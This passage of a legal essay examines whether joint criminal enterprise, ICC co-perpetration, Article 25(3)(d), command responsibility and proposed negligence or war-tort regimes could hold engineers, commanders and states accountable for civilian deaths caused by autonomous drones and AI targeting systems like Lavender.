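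Badar's complaint that JCE III demands less awareness than aiding and abetting is harder to dismiss. In the drone case, the second commander closed the roads but launched no drones. To convict him of aiding the killings, the prosecution would have to prove that the roadblocks had a substantial effect on them and that he knew the first commander's state of mind. He would have a fair chance of acquittal. Under JCE III, he would be guilty of murder if he saw that deaths were a real possibility and carried on with the plan.

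Winter replies that aiding and abetting is the graver charge. He compares it to murder, which requires intent, and contrasts murder with certain driving offences, for which English law used to require only negligence. The comparison would work if JCE III carried the lighter label, as careless driving does, but the tribunals gave it the heavier one.

In *Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court changed English law by holding that foreseeing a companion's crime is only evidence of an intent to assist or encourage it. In Karadžić's final appeal, the IRMCT judges said *Jogee* was not directly on point because it concerned accessories, whereas joint criminal enterprise is a form of "commission". They gave the heavier label as a reason for keeping the lower threshold, which is the opposite of Winter's principle.

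The mismatch is greatest for the gravest crimes. In 2004 the Appeals Chamber held that a participant can be guilty of genocide under JCE III without having genocidal intent, if it was foreseeable to him that someone else would commit genocide with that intent. The judges later refused Župljanin's request to require, for violent further crimes, that the accused intended to use violent means to carry out the plan.

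The tribunal answered such complaints by leaving the matter to sentencing. Martić argued that JCE III lowers the mental element without formally reducing the sentence. The Appeals Chamber replied that trial judges should consider how much the person contributed and which form of JCE applied. It also repeated an earlier admission that JCE may produce some disparities, because the law does not formally distinguish between members who contributed a great deal and those who contributed less.

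A shorter sentence would still leave the second commander with a murder conviction. Whether he deserves one depends on whether a verdict should reflect mainly what a person intended or also the dangers he knowingly helped to create, and evidence cannot settle that question. Lawmakers who preferred the first view could create a lesser offence of contributing to a foreseeable killing.

### Two changes to the drone case

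Suppose the two commanders are instead fighting a lawful campaign to capture the town, and nobody wants to expel its residents. They agree with the engineer to use the drones only against a barracks outside the town, where there are no civilians. She delivers the same software and reports the same error rate of one in ten. During the battle, the first commander decides on his own to send the drones into the streets, knowing they will probably kill civilians, and they kill forty.

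The first commander is guilty under the ICTY's recklessness standard. The engineer supplied the software, knew how often it failed and might have foreseen that a commander under pressure would misuse it. But the three had no common criminal purpose, so neither JCE I nor JCE III applies to her or to the second commander. If all three had agreed beforehand to send the drones into the streets, the prosecution could have argued that this agreement was itself a criminal plan.

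Suppose the plan is again to expel the residents, but the software has passed long tests in similar streets with almost no mistakes. The commanders and the engineer have good reason to believe the drones will not shoot civilians. A fault that no test revealed makes the software classify certain shadows as rifles, and the drones kill forty people on the first morning.

All three are still guilty of the expulsion under JCE I. On Gaeta's view, the first commander also carried out the attack that killed the forty. But he did not intend to kill civilians and was not aware of a substantial risk that the drones would kill them. He therefore did not commit murder, and there is no further crime for which the others could be liable under JCE III. The engineer and the second commander also lacked the awareness that JCE III requires.

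The prosecution would reply that driving people from their homes with armed drones is always dangerous, and that the accused need not have foreseen the exact fault. The argument would be strong if soldiers with rifles had gone in alongside the drones, which would resemble the *Tadić* judges' example of an expulsion at gunpoint. It is weaker when the only weapons were drones that had passed realistic tests. But if the first commander sees footage of the dead at noon and launches the same drones again that afternoon, he knows the danger. The engineer and the second commander can then also be guilty of the afternoon's killings if they have seen the footage and continue to help with the expulsion.

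## Which courts could apply the doctrine, and what would remain of the accountability gap

The engineer in the drone case would be guilty of the killings only before a court that accepts JCE III. Scharf and Bazzy name three courts that applied it: the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda and the Special Court for Sierra Leone. All three have closed, and their successor bodies handle only the work they left unfinished.

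### The standing of JCE III

The Cambodia tribunal, which tried Khmer Rouge leaders for crimes committed in the 1970s, rejected the extended form of joint criminal enterprise (JCE III) in 2010. Its judges accepted the basic and systemic forms but held that the extended form had not been customary law in 1975.

The ruling strictly concerns only the 1970s, because a court may not convict people under a rule that did not exist when they acted. But it also undermines *Tadić*. The ICTY's judges had relied heavily on trials held soon after the Second World War, and if those trials had established a rule on unplanned crimes, it would already have existed in 1975. The two treaties the judges cited date from 1997 and 1998, too late to show what the law was when the men of Jaskići died in 1992. *JCE Redux* (Karnavas, 2020) quotes a participant in the *Tadić* ruling who later admitted that the tribunal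 was wrong about JCE as customary law "insofar as it permits of a conviction without proof of intent".

A court trying someone for an attack committed today would have to decide what the customary rule is now. Prosecutors could point to the convictions at the three tribunals. The defence could point to Cambodia, to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which has never used JCE III, and to *Jogee*, in which the UK Supreme Court gave up a comparable foresight rule.

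The newest judgment comes from the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, a court in The Hague that has international judges but follows the structure of Kosovo's own courts. According to the court's *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026), its trial judges convicted Thaçi, a former president of Kosovo, and three other leaders of the Kosovo Liberation Army on 16 September 2026. They found that the four had contributed significantly to a common criminal purpose of targeting people they saw as the army's opponents. The convictions cover the murder of 96 people, the torture of 303 and the arbitrary detention of 385, and the sentences range from 13 to 25 years.

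All four had earlier argued before the appeal judges of the Kosovo Specialist Chambers that the court's founding law could not be read to include JCE, but the trial judges still used it. Idrizi reports in *What Comes Next After the Conviction Of Kosovo's Former President?* that the four are preparing to challenge their convictions, and Trampe and Stephan (2026), in *Flawed, but Forward*, criticise the judgment's "expansive interpretation of joint criminal enterprise".

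Rees and Gerry, in *Joint criminal enterprise in the Kosovo specialist chambers*, expected the court to have to decide whether to adopt JCE III, the extended form of the doctrine. The Thaçi verdict supports JCE in general more than it supports JCE III, because the plan the court describes already included arrests, mistreatment and killings, so the judges could have convicted under JCE I. In any case, the court deals only with crimes connected to the Kosovo conflict.

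That leaves national courts, but Coco thinks few states are likely to have written JCE III into their laws implementing the Rome Statute. Some have similar rules of their own. In 2014, prosecutors at the Cambodia tribunal cited the criminal codes of Australia, Canada, Ethiopia and other countries as punishing unintended but foreseeable crimes that arise from a joint enterprise. Under such a code, a court with jurisdiction over the engineer might convict her of the killings without ruling on customary law.

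Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, wrote in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that no one had been prosecuted, through joint criminal enterprise or any other mode of liability, for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems.

### What the International Criminal Court would use

In the 2007 case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's judges developed a theory of joint control instead of using JCE. It resembles the co-perpetratorship that the ICTY had rejected in *Stakić* a year earlier. As Coco sets out the test, the accused must share a plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime. Each must make an essential contribution, without which the plan would fail and nobody would commit the crime. They must also have the mental state the crime requires and know the facts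 that give them control over it.

The court still uses this approach. Völkerrechtsblog's *Echoes of Darfur* describes how the court convicted Ali Kushayb, a commander of the Janjaweed militia in Sudan, partly for taking part in crimes with others and partly for giving orders.

Suppose that the director of a software company supplies the recognition software in the drone case. He knows that the commanders mean to expel the town's residents. He does not care whether they succeed, but he renews the contract because it pays well.

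The director's contribution is probably not essential. If the commanders could buy similar software from a rival or send soldiers instead, the expulsion would go ahead without him. Only a supplier the commanders could not replace would meet the test, and Winter thought most developers are easy to replace.

The requirement of virtual certainty limits liability for the killings. At an error rate of one in ten, the drones would mark about 500 of the town's 5,000 civilians as fighters, so civilian deaths are virtually certain and the ICC would not need JCE III to impose liability for them. But if the software mistakes only one civilian in 10,000, and the mistakes are independent, there is about a 39% chance that it marks at least one civilian in the town. A court applying JCE III could well find that possibility substantial enough, although it falls far short of virtual certainty. JCE III would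 therefore extend liability most where the danger is moderate, provided that the commander's own recklessness is enough to make the killing a crime.

Article 25(3)(d), the rule on contributing to a crime by a group with a common purpose, fits the director much better. It requires only that he contribute intentionally, knowing that the group intends to commit the crime. He need not be irreplaceable or want the expulsion. Coco gives the similar example of a supplier who provides or maintains an AI system knowing that the client intends to use it for criminal activity. On intent, the ICC's rule is wider than JCE, which would require the director to intend to further the plan.

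Article 25(3)(d) is narrower than JCE III for unplanned killings. The director knows that the commanders intend an expulsion, but they have no intention to kill that he could know about unless the error rate is so high that the law treats the deaths as intended. A supplier who actively wants to further the group's criminal purpose may be more exposed to liability. Coco writes that such a person need not know which specific crime will result. That would bring Article 25(3)(d) closer to JCE III, but the only judicial authority he cites for it is a minority opinion.

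The opinion comes from the case of Germain Katanga, whom Scharf and Bazzy describe as a commander who coordinated the movement of arms and fighters for an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. Prosecutors first charged him as a principal perpetrator. In 2014 a majority of the judges convicted him as an accessory instead, because he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the group's crimes.

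Scharf and Bazzy take the *Katanga* judgment to mean that awareness of likely crimes is enough, and they praise it for putting "contribution and causation over mental state". Their reading goes too far, since the ICC reaffirmed in that judgment that recklessness is not enough. Katanga was also much closer to the crime than most software suppliers would be, since he was helping to organise an attack on a particular village.

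### Treating the machine as an accomplice

Scharf and Bazzy need their loose reading of *Katanga* because they want to apply it to systems such as Lavender, which only recommends targets and so is not an autonomous weapon. Lavender analyses data such as phone changes and shared WhatsApp groups, and scores Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their similarity to Hamas operatives. People who score above a threshold, which the Israeli military has changed over time, become potential targets.

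The best-known figures come from +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 men, with an error rate of up to 10%. They also reported that analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was male. At that speed, one analyst could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Scharf and Bazzy also write that strikes on AI-identified targets caused roughly 25,000 deaths. That number is much less reliable, because their footnote gives a count of targets from the first weeks of the war, not of deaths in strikes that AI had suggested.

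Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat such a system as a "digital co-perpetrator". The programmers, procurement officers, operators and commanders who knowingly relied on it despite its risks would be accessories to the resulting war crimes. The system itself would not stand trial or have legal personality.

The proposal conflicts with the wording of Article 25(3)(d), which, as Coco points out, refers to a "group of persons". Software can neither belong to such a group nor commit a crime to which a human could be an accessory. With Lavender, the fiction that the software is a co-perpetrator is also unnecessary, because the analysts and commanders are already a group of persons. A prosecutor would still have to prove that they shared a criminal purpose, and the fiction doesn't help with that.

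One of Scharf and Bazzy's own examples shows how little the machine's status can matter. In late 2023 an AI tool that analysed intercepted calls produced an estimated location for Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. The military approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The tool had helped find the right man, so a criminal court would have to decide whether the people who approved the strike knew that the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive.

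The proposed mental element is a bigger problem. Scharf and Bazzy would extend accessory liability to people who "knew or should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, but Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise, and the ICC has generally demanded a high degree of certainty that the crime would follow. A court could not avoid that rule through flexible interpretation, so states would have to amend the Statute.

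Prosecutors might do better with an argument from scale. Suppose a commander approves 100 strikes on people whom nobody has properly checked, knowing that one name in ten is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 names are right is about 1 in 38,000, so he is practically certain that at least one strike will hit the wrong person. But a war-crimes charge normally concerns a particular attack, and for each attack he could say that the target was probably a fighter. It is unclear whether a court would accept certainty about the series as knowledge about one strike.

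Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal, "digital subordinates", looks more promising at first because command responsibility can rest on negligence. Under Article 28, a military commander can be guilty if he should have known about his subordinates' crimes. They would adapt a commander's duties to AI, so that the duty to train subordinates became a duty to design, test and update the system. The duty to prevent crimes would include being able to halt the system, and any discipline would fall on the humans responsible. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders.

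The main objection to applying superior responsibility to autonomous weapons is the title of Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article, *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*. Coco, who cites her, explains that control over a weapon differs in kind from control over people. Superior responsibility also requires that a subordinate commit a crime, which a machine cannot do. Looking for human subordinates of the developers would not help either, because a programmer normally has no power to stop or punish the soldiers who use her software.

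If officers knowingly approve unlawful strikes on Lavender's recommendations, a superior who should have known and did nothing can still be guilty under ordinary command responsibility. But an officer who honestly believed a recommendation may have committed no crime, in which case the superior has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

### Is the gap any wider with machines?

Kevin Jon Heller, whose 2023 article prompted Bo's reply, thinks that critics overstate the importance of such cases. The law already leaves honest mistakes unpunished. A soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes is an enemy tank is not a war criminal, and neither is the operator of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller argues that an accountability gap is a concern only if it is larger than the one for human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he thinks autonomous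 weapons will misidentify fewer targets.

Whether Heller is right depends partly on whether one looks at the number or the share of wrongful deaths for which nobody can be convicted. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill 50 civilians in a campaign and that someone is criminally at fault for 10 of the deaths. Autonomous weapons would have wrongly killed 20, and someone would have been criminally at fault for one of those deaths. The number of deaths without a possible conviction falls from 40 to 19, but their share rises from 80% to 95%. Heller could cite the fall in number, and his critics could cite the rise in share. These figures are invented, and Bo doubts that anyone could supply real ones, because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors.

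Bo also rejects the comparison itself, because human and machine errors are linked. Engineers choose the training data, the system nominates a target, an analyst glances at it and a commander approves the strike. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone in such a chain can conclude that someone else was to blame. Aviation suggests that courts may also make the opposite mistake and blame people who had little control. As autopilots took over more of the flying, pilots remained responsible even though they had less and less control.

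Heller has the stronger argument about the individual soldier. If an honest mistake with a rifle is not a crime, it is hard to see why the same mistake with a drone should be. But that does not justify accepting the existing accountability gap, and Bo is more convincing on this point. Prosecutions for unlawful attacks are rare even when no AI is involved, which she attributes partly to a lack of political will and to laws aimed mainly at intended harm. She expects future cases to depend more on whether people failed to supervise a system and which risks they could foresee. That approach would cover a commander who keeps launching drones after seeing footage of dead civilians, but not one whose drones fail without warning.

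### Liability without a criminal plan

Joint criminal enterprise would do little to close the accountability gap that Heller and Bo discuss. It extends liability for a crime that someone has committed to other people, but only if they shared a criminal plan. Most honest mistakes and careless deployments happen in campaigns without such a plan.

In 2025, Igor Vuletić proposed a different remedy, an offence of negligent deployment. It would suit a commander who sends out drones without reading the test reports on his desk. He may not be reckless, because he did not know of the danger, but he should have known. The offence would not require a common purpose or a second criminal, and it would describe his conduct more accurately than murder does. However, an offence limited to deployment would not cover careless developers. Extending it to them would take more than a change of wording, because,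 as Coco notes, manufacturers of autonomous weapons do not typically owe a duty of care to the forces that deploy them or to the people they may harm.

An offence of negligent deployment would also fail to cover the forty deaths in the version of the drone case with the hidden fault, because the commanders had no reason to distrust the software. Christine Carpenter, whose proposal Coco describes, would allow strict criminal liability for "ultrahazardous" AI attacks. Courts would consider how great the risk was, whether reasonable care could have removed it and how unusual the activity was. This could close more of the gap, but only by convicting people who had taken every precaution.

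Rebecca Crootof's war torts would avoid that injustice by making the state that used the weapon pay compensation for serious violations of the laws of war, even if no individual was at fault. The families of the forty could then receive money without proving what any engineer or commander knew. But compensation does not punish anyone. If the commanders had planned the expulsion, it would be a poor substitute for convicting them, and a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war. War torts are therefore most useful for true accidents, which JCE cannot cover.

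States would have to agree to most of these changes, and Scharf and Bazzy observe that states are increasingly reluctant to accept binding rules that might constrain their security. One place they could agree is the weapons talks in Geneva, where governments decided in November 2026 to begin developing rules on autonomous weapons. Since 2019 the talks have had a general principle on individual accountability, cited by Coco, that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This rules out holding the drone responsible, but it does not settle whether the engineer, the commander or the state should answer for the deaths, or whether carelessness should be enough to convict.
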